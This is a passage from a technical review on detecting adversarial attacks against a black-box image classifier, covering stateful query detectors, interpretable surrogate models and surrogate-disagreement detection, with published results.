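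Feng and colleagues tried a stricter threshold, which made Blacklight flag queries that were less similar to each other. Its false positive rate rose from 0.2% to 0.9%, and every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. Against Blacklight combined with PIHA, a detector that uses a different kind of hash, the attacks succeeded between 63% and 95% of the time.

They also attacked the original stateful detector by switching accounts. Square needed an average of 2 accounts, SurFree 3 and HopSkipJump 21, far fewer than the 288 in the 2019 test. The comparison is rough because the attack settings differed, but a limit of 50 queries per account does little to stop an attack that needs only 67, as Square did here.

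Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, explain why tuning the threshold has limited value. The detector uses the same threshold for a pair of attack queries and a pair of clean images, so catching wider-spaced attacks means flagging more clean images. For a detector with false positive rate $\alpha$, they show that it can catch a change $\delta$ between two queries only if

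$$\|\delta\| \le \frac{K_U}{K_L}\cdot\frac{M}{1-\alpha}$$

where $M$ is the average distance between two clean images, and $K_U$ and $K_L$ are the most and the least that the detector's features stretch distances. This limit is very loose. Even with no false positives, it allows changes as large as the typical distance between unrelated images. Their experiments are more informative. With up to a million clean images, catching the same share of attack queries required more false positives as the changes grew larger, for both Blacklight and PIHA.

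### Newer detectors

Honest users also send similar images. A security camera can send hundreds of nearly identical frames, and a patient may photograph the same mole several times. The clinic itself could trigger false alarms by running a sliding-mask detector from the previous section, because it would send the vendor hundreds of nearly identical copies of one image.

*Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) attributes many false alarms to comparing each query only with its nearest match. Its detector instead links queries in a graph, where attack queries tend to form one dense cluster and harmless ones tend to form several scattered clusters.

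Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, use the classifier's scores to tell the two apart. Their detector first collects similar queries, much as Blacklight does but with some randomness in the rounding. Once it has at least 15, it takes the class predicted for the first image and follows that class's score through the sequence. An attacker chooses each query in response to earlier answers, so the scores tend to drift. The detector looks for this drift with the Ljung-Box test:

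$$Q = n(n+2)\sum_{j=1}^{h}\frac{r_j^2}{n-j}$$

Here $n$ is the number of queries, $r_j$ is the correlation between scores $j$ queries apart, and $h$ is the largest gap considered. A large $Q$ means that earlier scores help predict later ones. The detector raises an alarm if a $Q$ at least as large as the one observed would occur by chance less than 2.5% of the time. It needs the scores, which the vendor has even if customers see only labels.

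The researchers compared the new detector with Blacklight on 100 attack sequences and 300 harmless ones, each 50 images long. A third of the harmless sequences were unrelated images, a third were noisy copies of one image and a third were camera frames. Both detectors caught every attack. Blacklight also flagged 66% of the harmless sequences on CIFAR-10 and 63% on ImageNet, while the new detector flagged none. Blacklight would do better on ordinary traffic, which contains fewer near-duplicates than these tests. The new detector might do worse on some harmless sequences, because a patient moving a phone slowly towards a mole could also make the scores drift.

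The evidence that it resists adjusted attacks is weaker. Lee and colleagues ran adjusted versions of HopSkipJump and Boundary against the first stage, and neither succeeded within 50,000 queries. But the same attacks also failed completely against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, where Feng and colleagues had succeeded 82% and 98% of the time, so the 2026 versions were probably weaker than Feng's. The test also left out NES and Square, and nobody tried to disguise the drift in the scores.

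Blacklight has continued to do badly in recent tests. Lee and colleagues evaded it with small changes spread across the image, without needing many queries to learn its settings. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) reports that Blacklight detected none of the attacks on ImageNet when a label-only method varied its queries at random.

When *AdvQDet* (2024) finds a match, it can return the stored answer to the earlier query instead of a rejection, which gives the attacker less to learn from. An attacker testing small changes would keep getting the same answer, while an honest user with two similar photographs would usually get the right label for both. Returning random labels would be riskier because, as Feng and colleagues point out, a user who sent the same image twice could get a wrong label. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient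 Confusion* describes a way to mislead attackers without detecting them, by adjusting the returned scores while preserving correct predictions.

### Attacks that leave no history

Keeping one query history for all accounts makes it harder to hide an attack by splitting it among several accounts, but a history kept by the clinic still misses queries an attacker sends directly to the vendor.

An attacker with a substitute model may also need only one query. Chen and colleagues trained a substitute on the same CIFAR-10 data as the target and made adversarial examples with a budget of $\varepsilon = 0.05$. Without any earlier queries to the target, FGSM examples fooled it 73.8% of the time and untargeted Carlini-Wagner examples 59.1%. Targeted examples succeeded 18.8% of the time. A detector may notice the queries used to train a substitute on the target's answers, and Hooda and colleagues mention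 one that forced such attackers to open as many as 65 accounts. But an attacker who can get labelled images elsewhere can train a substitute without those queries.

Chen and colleagues suggest combining stateful detection with ensemble adversarial training, which trains the classifier on adversarial examples made for several other networks. The combination reduced the three success rates to 14.4%, 16.4% and 1.0%, but the error rate on clean images rose from 7.8% to 14.6%. The method also requires retraining the classifier, which the clinic can't do.

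Someone who has the classifier's weights, such as a dishonest employee of the vendor, can run the whole attack offline. The defender then receives a single altered image, with no similar queries in the history, and has to judge it from the image alone.

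## Building an interpretable surrogate of an image classifier

A defender who has only the altered image and the classifier's label can check the label against a surrogate, a simpler model that the defender trains on the classifier's outputs to imitate it. When the two disagree about an image, an attack is one possible reason. If the surrogate is a rule-based model, such as a decision tree, the defender can also read the conditions behind each of its answers. How well this works depends on how closely a readable model can imitate an image classifier. Most research on that question has aimed to explain classifiers, not defend them.

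### Fitting the surrogate and measuring its fidelity

The basic procedure is short:

1. Collect images like those the classifier will have to label. They don't need correct labels.
2. Send each image $x$ to the classifier and record its answer, $C(x)$.
3. Train a readable model $g$ on these pairs, using the classifier's answer where ordinary training would use the correct label.
4. Compare the two models on images left out of step 3.

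In the usual arrangement, which *Concept Tree* (2019) describes, the black box goes on making the decisions and the surrogate tree only explains them.

Step 4 measures fidelity, the share of images on which the surrogate gives the same label as the classifier:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[g(x_i) = C(x_i)\big]$$

The term in the sum is 1 when the labels match and 0 when they don't. Accuracy has the same formula with the correct label $y_i$ in place of $C(x_i)$, but fidelity and accuracy can differ a lot. If the classifier is 90% accurate and the surrogate has 90% fidelity, the surrogate's accuracy could be anywhere from 80%, if every disagreement is on an image the classifier labels correctly, to 100%, if every disagreement corrects one of the classifier's errors.

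A surrogate can match a 95% accurate classifier on 95% of inputs and still repeat none of its mistakes. *NN2Rules* (2022) therefore also measures fidelity on only the test inputs that the network gets wrong. A surrogate that repeats none of the mistakes would be useless for studying them but ideal for detecting them, because it would disagree with the classifier only on the inputs the classifier gets wrong.

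A global surrogate imitates the classifier on every image, while a local surrogate imitates it only on variations of one image. Methods for building surrogates differ in the access they need. Pedagogical extraction uses only the network's answers, so the clinic can do it with a black-box classifier. Decompositional extraction builds rules from the network's weights or activations.

### TREPAN

Ordinary algorithms for growing decision trees run short of data. Every split divides the examples, so the lowest splits depend on very few. Craven and Shavlik (1995), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, got round this with TREPAN, which can always ask the network to label more examples. It works as follows:

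1. Label all the training examples with the network's answers, and start with a tree that has a single leaf.
2. Find the leaf $n$ where a split could improve fidelity most, which is the one with the highest value of $\text{reach}(n) \times (1 - \text{fidelity}(n))$. Here reach is the share of inputs that end up at that leaf.
3. If fewer than 1,000 examples reach the leaf, make up new ones that satisfy every condition on the path to it, and query the network for their labels.
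4. Choose the single condition that best separates the classes, then try to improve it by adding others, to get a test such as "at least 2 of these 3 conditions hold".
5. Go back to step 2 until each leaf almost certainly contains one class, or the tree has 15 splits.

For example, a leaf with 70% fidelity that 20% of inputs reach scores 0.06. A leaf with 95% fidelity that 50% of inputs reach scores 0.025, so it comes after the first.

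Craven and Shavlik tested the method on four problems, none of which involved images. C4.5 is an ordinary tree algorithm trained on the correct labels:

| Task | Inputs | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Splits in TREPAN's tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 13 | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 11.8 |
| DNA promoters | 57 | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 9.2 |
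| Protein-coding DNA | 64 | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 10.0 |
| Congressional votes | 15 | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 11.2 |

Trees trained to imitate the network were better and smaller than trees trained on the correct labels. On the protein-coding task, C4.5 needed 155 splits.

With two classes, exactly one of the models is right in each disagreement, so the gap between their accuracies in the table shows how often the network was right. It was right in about 60% of disagreements on the promoter task and 67% to 73% on the other three, so on ordinary data a disagreement more often meant that the surrogate was wrong.

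*A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) notes that TREPAN handles only two classes, and describes two successors, ANN-DT and DecText, that extract trees from any black box. According to *A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022), other researchers kept TREPAN's sampling but grew a standard tree, or removed unimportant inputs first to get fewer rules.

### The trouble with pixels

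Each input in Craven and Shavlik's tasks had a fixed meaning. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, and none means anything alone, so a condition such as "pixel 412 is darker than 0.3" doesn't describe a cat. If the cat moves slightly to the left, most pixel values change while the label stays the same, so a tree over pixels needs separate branches for every position, size and angle.

TREPAN would also lose its main advantage, the ability to generate its own examples. It draws each input at random from that input's usual range of values, which for pixels would produce something like television static. Papernot and colleagues found that a substitute trained on noise images learned nothing useful, and a surrogate would probably do no better. The clinic would have to use real photographs, which run out quickly as the tree grows. After ten levels of even splits, 50,000 images leave about 49 at each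 node.

Boutay, Leblanc and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining CNN Classifications Using Small Patches*, measured how many rules images can require. Their rules combine pixel values with conditions on small patches, such as "this 7-by-7 patch has at least a 68% probability of belonging to a zero". One rule for the digit 0 has three patch conditions and one pixel condition, and it covers 3,362 training images without an error. The full results for the two familiar datasets were:

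| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 1,825 | 22,233 |
| Average conditions per rule | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| Average training images covered by a rule | 473 | 6 |
| Fidelity on test images | 99.05% | 76.55% |
| Test images that match no rule | 2.1% | 24.4% |

Each CIFAR-10 rule is short, but 22,000 rules are too many to read, and a rule that covers six images is close to memorization. The fidelity figure is also inflated, because Boutay and colleagues count an image that matches no rule as an agreement. Among the CIFAR-10 images that matched a rule, fidelity works out to about 69%.

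The probabilities in the patch conditions come from a separate neural network that was only 33% accurate on CIFAR-10 patches, so the reader has to trust a second opaque model to understand the first. The clinic also could not apply the method to its vendor's classifier, because the method requires a network built around those probabilities.

### Rules over a network's filters

The alternative is to use features that the classifier has already learned. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, and in the later layers some filters respond to recognisable things, such as trees or crowds. Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi (2020), in *ERIC*, turned these responses into conditions for rules:

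1. Run the training images through the network and measure how strongly each filter in a late layer responds to each image.
2. Call a filter "on" for an image if its response is above its own average, and "off" otherwise.
3. Grow a decision tree that predicts the network's label from these on/off values. Each path from the root to a leaf is a rule.
4. Look at the ten images that activate each filter most, and give the filter a name.

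They tested ERIC on photographs of three types of road scene at a time, using a network with 512 filters in its last convolutional layer. For desert roads, forest roads and streets, one of the 25 rules was:

> IF crowd AND NOT grass THEN street

This is a poor definition of a street, but it works when the only alternatives are deserts and forests. The rules also reproduced some of the network's mistakes. Both models labelled a forest road as a street because the photograph showed people and no grass.

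On those three classes, the network was 94.7% accurate and the rules were 90.3% accurate. Across all ten combinations of classes, the rule sets had 25 to 36 rules, and the loss of accuracy ranged from almost nothing to 21 percentage points. Extracting rules from several layers at once reduced accuracy further and made the rule set grow exponentially.

Padalkar, Wang and Gupta (2023), in *NeSyFOLD*, replaced the tree with an algorithm that learns general rules and their exceptions. It also names the filters automatically, by checking which labelled objects each filter responds to. In a set of nine rules for bathrooms, bedrooms and kitchens, the first rule comes to this once its exceptions are written out:

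> IF cabinet1 AND (cabinet4 OR cabinet8) AND (cabinet2 OR NOT bed1) AND (cabinet5 OR cabinet6 OR NOT countertop-toilet-sink) THEN kitchen

Padalkar and colleagues paraphrase this as a room with cabinets, no bed and no combination of countertop, toilet and sink. The paraphrase is stricter than the rule, because a photograph that activates the bed filter can still count as a kitchen if it also activates the "cabinet2" filter. The nine rules are short but still easy to misread, particularly when several filters share a name.

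Fidelity fell quickly as the number of classes grew:

| Dataset | NeSyFOLD fidelity | NeSyFOLD rules | ERIC fidelity | ERIC rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 types of room | 93% | 12 | 89% | 12 |
| 3 types of room | 85% | 21 | 82% | 25 |
| 5 types of room | 67% | 52 | 65% | 36 |
| 10 types of room | 23% | 32 | 39% | 42 |
| German traffic signs | 75% | 134 | 73% | 125 |
| MNIST | 91% | 90 | 93% | 86 |

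The 23% is an average over runs that varied widely, with a standard deviation of 19 points. MNIST shows that ten classes don't have to be a problem when the images are simple, but the clinic's photographs are probably more like images of rooms than images of handwritten digits.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a way to shrink the rule sets, often by more than 60%, without losing fidelity. The method uses a penalty during training that allows only a few filters to respond strongly to each class, so the vendor would have to apply it when training the network.

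With either method, the surrogate still depends on the classifier it is supposed to check. ERIC and NeSyFOLD replace only the end of the network, so an attack that activates the wrong filters will also corrupt the rules' inputs. The clinic could avoid this by taking filter responses from an open network and fitting rules that predict the vendor's labels, but the rules' conditions would then depend on another opaque model.

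### Convolutional rules and the limits of inner layers

Burkhardt, Brugger and colleagues (2020), in *Rule Extraction from Binary Neural Networks with Convolutional Rules for Model Validation*, kept pixels but made the rules move. Each rule applies to a small window and slides across the image as a filter does, so it doesn't need a separate version for every position. With the pixels of a 3-by-3 window numbered 1 to 9, and every pixel either black or white, one of their examples is

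$$(x_6 \wedge \neg x_8) \vee x_9$$

The formula is true if pixel 6 is white and pixel 8 is black, or if pixel 9 is white. The researchers fitted one such formula to each filter and chained the formulas layer by layer to imitate the whole network. The method requires a network in which each layer's outputs can take only two values, and images converted to dots of pure black and white, or of pure colours.

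They compared the chain with a search that saw only the input images and the network's labels, on the task of telling one class from the rest. The chain had higher fidelity on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes), but only slightly higher on CIFAR-10. Its advantage in accuracy was less certain. Over black-box rules fitted to the network's labels, it was statistically significant on Fashion-MNIST ($p = 0.03$) but not on MNIST ($p = 0.59$) or CIFAR-10 ($p = 0.08$). The clinic, which can only do the black-box search, might therefore lose little on colour photographs, though neither method did well on them.

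The formulas were also hard to read. When Burkhardt and colleagues allowed only a few terms, the rules often picked out a single pixel. With 150 terms, they had to add all the terms together into one picture to make sense of them.

Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, asked whether better rules exist and researchers have just failed to find them. They took one layer at a time and looked for rules of the form "at least $M$ of these $N$ inputs are on" that predict whether a given neuron is on. For each rule $R$, they minimised

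$$L(R) = E(R) + \beta\, C(R)$$

where $E$ is the share of examples on which the rule gets the neuron wrong, $C$ is the rule's complexity, and $\beta$ sets the price of complexity. To get $C$, they wrote the rule out in full with ANDs and ORs, took the logarithm of its length, and divided by the logarithm for the longest possible rule. For a neuron with 128 inputs, "at least 2 of 3" has a complexity of about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

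By varying $\beta$, they could trace the best available trade-off between simplicity and accuracy in each layer. In the inner layers of networks trained on MNIST, they often found no rule that was both simple and accurate, and in some layers errors remained however complex the rules became. They think many inputs have too little effect individually to be included in a rule but have a large effect together. As a shortcut, the search tried inputs in order of their weights, so it may have missed some better rules. On small networks, though, it did almost as well as a method that is guaranteed to find the best rule.

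The final layer was much easier. With a mild penalty on complexity, rules with a complexity of 0.06 or less were 98.7% to 99.9% accurate on three datasets. Some of that accuracy is trivial, since a rule that always answers "no" for one of ten equally common classes is right 90% of the time. The final layer of a fourth network, whose earlier layers had learned to compress images instead of classifying them, had no accurate rules. These results fit those from ERIC and NeSyFOLD, which work best near the network's output. Rules for those layers describe how the network combines its features, but not how it computes them from the pixels.

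The rules that replaced an MNIST network's final layer unexpectedly labelled 376 of 1,000 FGSM images correctly, although all 1,000 had fooled the network.

### Surrogates for a single image

A readable model that can't imitate the classifier everywhere may still do so near one image. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the best-known method of this kind, LIME. It divides the image into patches of similar pixels, greys out random selections of them, and queries the classifier with each altered copy. Then it fits a linear model $g(z') = w \cdot z'$, where $z'$ is a list with a 1 for each visible patch and a 0 for each grey one. The fit minimises

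$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here $f(z)$ is the classifier's probability for the class in question, or 1 or 0 if it returns only labels. The weight $\pi_x$ decreases as the distance $D$ from the original image increases, so the copies most like the original count most. LIME also limits the number of patches with non-zero weights, for instance to ten. A large positive patch weight means the patch supports the label.

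Ribeiro and colleagues point out that patches can't explain some behaviour. If a classifier calls sepia photographs "retro", no particular patch is responsible. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) adds that the linear model can be very different from the network, that each image needs its own fit, and that grey is an arbitrary way to represent a missing patch. Ribeiro and colleagues took about ten minutes to explain one prediction of the ImageNet network Inception. In a separate timing test on a simpler model, they used 5,000 samples. With that many samples per image, a clinic with 1,000 images a day would make 5 million queries a day.

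The surrogate can be a tree instead of a linear model. In *LIMEtree* (2020), trees of unlimited depth had perfect fidelity to Inception v3 on 100 ImageNet images, measured over every combination of visible and hidden patches. Perfect fidelity was guaranteed because such a tree can give each combination its own leaf. Ten patches could require 1,024 leaves, so high fidelity is worth little unless the tree's size is limited.

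*Black Box Explanation by Learning Image Exemplars in the Latent Feature Space* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2020) presents ABELE, a method that varies an image without using grey patches. ABELE uses an autoencoder to compress the image to a few numbers (4 for MNIST, 8 for Fashion-MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10). It varies these numbers, turns each variation back into a picture, and runs the classifier on it to get a label. It then trains a decision tree to predict the labels from the numbers. A rule from the tree about the third of 16 numbers would mean nothing to a reader, so ABELE shows pictures that satisfy the rule and others that break it. For one handwritten 9, the pictures showed that the classifier would label it a 4 if the top of the loop had a gap.

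ABELE had higher local fidelity than LIME when the classifier was a random forest (a large collection of decision trees). For deep networks, LIME was slightly more faithful, although ABELE's results varied less from image to image. ABELE's autoencoder may discard the evidence of an attack. Its average error when rebuilding CIFAR-10 test images was 45, presumably in brightness levels out of 255, while a typical attack changes each pixel value by at most 8. ABELE's tree therefore imitates the classifier on rough copies that probably don't contain the perturbation.

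### How a faithful surrogate can mislead

A surrogate can have high fidelity and still omit the most important rule. Wilhelm and Zweig (2024) prove this for decision trees in *Hacking a surrogate model approach to XAI*, using a fictional bank that lends only to high-salaried elves and never to ogres. A regulator asks for a surrogate tree and limits its depth to keep it readable.

The usual algorithm picks each question by how well it separates approved from refused applicants. It measures this with the Gini impurity, which is 0 for a group with a single outcome and 0.5 for an even mixture. Let $p_e$ be the share of elves in the sample and $p_s$ the share of applicants with high salaries, and assume that the two are independent. Asking about species leaves the ogres as a pure group, because the bank refuses them all. The elves remain mixed, with a share $p_s$ approved. The average impurity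 is then

$$G(\text{species}) = 2p_e p_s(1 - p_s)$$

By the same reasoning, $G(\text{salary}) = 2p_e p_s(1 - p_e)$. The difference between them is

$$G(\text{species}) - G(\text{salary}) = 2p_e p_s(p_e - p_s)$$

The algorithm chooses the split with the lower impurity, so it splits on salary first whenever elves are more common than high salaries. With 60% elves and 50% high salaries, for example, the impurities are 0.30 for species and 0.24 for salary. Wilhelm and Zweig extend this to any number of independent conditions and show that the tree tests them in order from the rarest to the most common. A bank that can choose the sample only has to fill it with elves to move the species split to the bottom of the tree, where the depth limit removes it.

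Leaving out the rule that excludes every ogre hardly lowers the surrogate's fidelity. Suppose the bank also requires applicants to own a house, and that 50% of the sample have high salaries, 60% own a house and 90% are elves. A tree limited to two splits tests salary and home ownership, and predicts approval for everyone who passes both. It misclassifies only the ogres among them, who make up $0.5 \times 0.6 \times 0.1 = 3\%$ of the sample, so its fidelity is 97%.

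Having the regulator choose the sample helps only partly. In another of their cases, elves and ogres are equally common, and the bank refuses ogres with medium salaries but accepts elves who earn the same. Species becomes the tree's first question only when more than half of all applicants have medium salaries. The bank could therefore be refusing half of all ogres because of their species while the tree starts with salary.

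The proofs cover simple lending rules with independent conditions, and Wilhelm and Zweig leave more complex systems to further research. A tree with no depth limit would also reveal the rule, and when the bank refuses every ogre, counting approvals by species is enough to reveal it. But the same underlying problem applies to image classifiers, because fidelity is an average over a sample and barely changes when a behaviour affects few of the sampled images. The clinic should therefore choose its own images instead of accepting the vendor's, and measure fidelity separately for groups such as different skin tones or cameras. A sample of ordinary photographs still contains no adversarial examples, so high fidelity on it doesn't show how the surrogate will respond to one.

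## Flagging images on which the classifier and its surrogate disagree

The simplest way to use a surrogate is to give each image to both models and flag it if their labels differ. The surrogate's fidelity on clean images, $\phi_{\text{clean}}$, and its fidelity on successful adversarial examples, $\phi_{\text{adv}}$, determine how well this works.

$$\text{false positive rate} = 1-\phi_{\text{clean}}, \qquad \text{detection rate} = 1-\phi_{\text{adv}}$$

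A surrogate with 80% fidelity disagrees with the classifier on 20% of clean images, so a clinic that classifies 1,000 clean images a day would flag 200 of them. The defender can't lower this rate by moving a threshold, because two labels either match or don't. A false positive rate of 5% requires 95% fidelity. Boutay and colleagues' rules for CIFAR-10 would flag 23% of clean photographs and leave unchecked any that match no rule.

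When an attack fools the classifier, the surrogate may give the correct label, a different wrong label, or the same wrong label. The attack goes undetected only in the last case. If that happens in 20% of successful attacks, the detection rate for those attacks is 80%.

A detector that flagged images at random would have equal detection and false positive rates, so the useful measure is the difference between them, $\phi_{\text{clean}}-\phi_{\text{adv}}$. If the surrogate matched the classifier on every image, the detector would never flag anything. If the surrogate guessed at random among ten classes, the detector would flag 90% of both attacked and clean images. The method therefore needs a surrogate that imitates the classifier well on clean images and badly on attacked ones.

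These two requirements may conflict. Goodfellow (2018) notes in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that adversarial examples made on an attacker's substitute model transfer better to the target as the substitute learns the target's class boundaries more accurately. Detection depends on whether examples transfer the other way, from the classifier to its surrogate, but a closer resemblance probably increases transfer in both directions. A better surrogate would then raise fewer false alarms but miss more attacks.

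The number of classes matters too. If the clinic's classifier only distinguishes melanomas from moles, each image has only one wrong label, so every attack that also fools the surrogate goes undetected. With many classes, the surrogate can choose a different wrong label from the classifier, which exposes the attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) cites a large study in which targeted examples rarely transferred with their target label. Untargeted attacks may be harder to catch, since Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy found that two quite different models usually chose the same wrong class when both were wrong.

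### How often attacks carry over to simpler models

In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) measured transfer between five kinds of model on MNIST: a neural network, logistic regression, an SVM, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image by looking up the most similar training images. They made adversarial examples for each model and tested them on all the others. For the neural network they used FGSM with $\varepsilon = 0.25$.

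The decision tree was the most vulnerable, misclassifying between 47.20% and 89.29% of the examples, depending on which model the attack had targeted. The neural network misclassified between 0.82% and 38.27%, and the nearest-neighbour classifier was also fairly resistant. The linear models were easier to fool. The SVM, for instance, misclassified 91.43% of the examples made to attack logistic regression.

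A tree that misclassifies an adversarial image still raises an alarm if its wrong label differs from the network's. So if an attack fools the network every time and the tree misclassifies 89.29% of the images, the detection rate is at least 10.71% and could be much higher. FGSM changes nearly every pixel and can push many of them across the tree's thresholds, so the tree may be fragile rather than share the network's mistakes. Papernot and colleagues don't report how often the models chose the same wrong label. They also trained their models on the correct labels, whereas a tree trained to imitate the network might copy more of its weaknesses.

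Targeted attacks give a better estimate of how often two models will agree on a wrong label, because a targeted attack succeeds on the second model only if that model also gives the target label. In *Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems* (2020), decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers resisted targeted examples made for a neural network better than an SVM and a linear classifier did. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports one proposed reason for such results, which is that gradient-based attacks search a small region around the image, and for many other models that region doesn't contain the target class.

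Results on loan applications were much less encouraging. *Explaining Deep Learning Models with Constrained Adversarial Examples* (2019) describes a search for changes to an application that would reverse a neural network's decision. Of these changes, 86.1% also reversed the decision of a random forest of 100 trees. Because there were only two possible decisions, comparing the two models would have caught the remaining 13.9%. However, the researchers wanted changes that would explain the decision to an applicant, and such changes probably carry over to another model more easily than faint pixel noise.

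*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) relates transfer to three things: how steep the gradients of the receiving model are, how well the two models' gradients line up, and how much the loss that the attacker optimises varies. The linear approximation used to derive FGSM shows why steepness and alignment matter. Suppose that an attacker with an $L_2$ budget of $\varepsilon$ moves an image along the gradient of the classifier's loss. The surrogate's loss $J_g$ then rises by about

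$$\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x J_g\|_2\,\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. With a budget of 0.5 and a surrogate gradient of length 4, the rise is 1.8 if $\cos\theta = 0.9$ and only 0.2 if $\cos\theta = 0.1$. A defender would therefore like a surrogate whose output changes slowly, and in different directions from the classifier's. The formula covers logistic regression and SVMs but not a single tree, whose output stays constant until a pixel crosses a threshold and then jumps.

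### Five surrogates and three tests

Feldsar, Mayer and Rauber tested the idea most directly in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Using Surrogate Models* (2023). They assumed that simple models would react differently from a convolutional network to perturbations designed for that network. They trained five kinds of surrogate on the network's predictions: a nearest-neighbour model, a decision tree, logistic regression, an SVM and Gaussian naive Bayes, which treats each input feature as separate evidence for a class.

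Each surrogate received one of three kinds of input:

- The raw pixels.
- A histogram of edge directions in each part of the image, which came to 392 numbers for the greyscale datasets and 324 for CIFAR-10.
- The activations that feed the network's last layer, usually condensed to 16, 32 or 64 numbers by principal component analysis.

Let $F(x)$ be the classifier's probabilities and $g(x)$ the surrogate's. For a tree, the probability of a class is its share of the training images in the leaf that the new image reaches. The three tests are:

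1. **Prediction deviation** flags the image if the two labels differ.
2. **Distance deviation** flags it if $\|F(x)-g(x)\|_1 > \tau$. The distance runs from 0 for identical probabilities to 2 for complete certainty about different classes.
3. **Confidence drop** flags it if the surrogate's highest probability, $\max_c g(x)_c$, is below a threshold.

Suppose, for a disguised melanoma, the classifier outputs probabilities of 0.10 for melanoma, 0.85 for mole and 0.05 for anything else, and the surrogate outputs 0.40, 0.45 and 0.15. Both models choose "mole", so prediction deviation accepts the image. The distance is 0.30 + 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.80, which is above the threshold of 0.39 that Feldsar's team used for logistic regression on CIFAR-10 but below the 1.03 they used for the SVM. The surrogate's confidence of 0.45 is below their confidence thresholds for both logistic regression (0.75) and the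 SVM (0.52).

Prediction deviation works with labels alone, while distance deviation needs the classifier's scores. Confidence drop doesn't compare the two models, so in principle it doesn't need the scores either, but in practice it worked well only with activations.

Feldsar and colleagues set each distance or confidence threshold so that the detector flagged 5% of clean training images. They then tried all 31 combinations of the five surrogates, requiring a minimum number of votes to flag an image. Voting is especially useful for prediction deviation, which has no threshold to adjust. A logistic regression classifier that Papernot's team trained through Amazon's service was 92.17% accurate on MNIST, so a logistic regression surrogate of a nearly perfect network probably disagrees with it on about 8% of clean digits. When Feldsar's team flagged a digit only if both a logistic regression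 surrogate and a nearest-neighbour surrogate disagreed with the network, the false positive rate was 2.45%.

The surrogates also had plenty of training data, with 60,000 images for each greyscale dataset and 50,000 for CIFAR-10. When Papernot's team tried to imitate an MNIST network starting from 100 digits, logistic regression matched at most 69.20% of its labels and an SVM 11.98%.

The tests covered 23 attack settings on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Twelve were individual attacks: Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool, JSMA (which changes a limited number of influential pixels), and FGSM, BIM and PGD with budgets of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The other eleven were universal versions of the same attacks, excluding Carlini-Wagner, and each built up one perturbation for a whole batch of images. Each setting used 1,000 attacked images, 300 to choose the ensemble and 700 to test it.

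They chose the ensemble with the highest value of

$$h = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,D\,(100-P)}{\beta^2 D + (100-P)}$$

where $D$ is the detection rate and $P$ the false positive rate, both in percent. They set $\beta = 1.5$ to give more weight to false positives, but the score still barely responds to them. For a detector that catches 90% of attacks, cutting the false positive rate from 5% to 1% raises $h$ only from 93.4 to 96.0. If attacks are rare, that cut would remove four fifths of the clinic's false alarms.

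### How they compared with other detectors

The table gives the average detection rate over seven kinds of attack, with the false positive rate in brackets, all in percent. The universal attacks together count as one kind.

| Detector | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction deviation | 91.4 (2.5) | 88.9 (6.5) | 75.5 (4.1) |
| Distance deviation | 92.0 (4.8) | 97.9 (5.6) | 87.9 (5.9) |
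| Confidence drop | 89.1 (4.9) | 97.8 (5.5) | 82.3 (7.3) |
| Prediction deviation with confidence drop | 93.2 (5.8) | 98.7 (6.4) | 93.3 (4.7) |
| Feature squeezing | 97.1 (3.0) | 62.4 (4.5) | 39.2 (3.0) |
| MagNet | 100.0 (5.3) | 91.7 (7.3) | 79.4 (7.3) |
| PixelDefend | 98.4 (5.0) | 64.8 (5.9) | 40.6 (5.5) |
| Subset scanning | 96.1 (4.6) | 79.8 (4.9) | 58.9 (4.9) |

Feldsar and colleagues report a detection rate of 98.26% for the combined detector on CIFAR-10. This seems to be a misprint for 93.26%, which is the average of their rates for the separate attacks and also gives their value of $h$.

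On MNIST, all four rival detectors caught more attacks than the surrogates did. On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, distance deviation and the combined detector caught more than any rival. The surrogates' main advantage was that they seldom failed completely. On CIFAR-10, PixelDefend and subset scanning each caught less than 9% of Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool and JSMA images, while distance deviation caught between 68% and 83%.

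The comparison is probably unfair to feature squeezing. Its developers reported a detection rate of 85% on CIFAR-10, but Feldsar and colleagues say they couldn't reproduce those results. They suspect the two teams generated the attacks differently. In their tests, feature squeezing caught 96% of Carlini-Wagner images but none of the BIM or PGD images, whose perturbations may have been too large for squeezing to undo.

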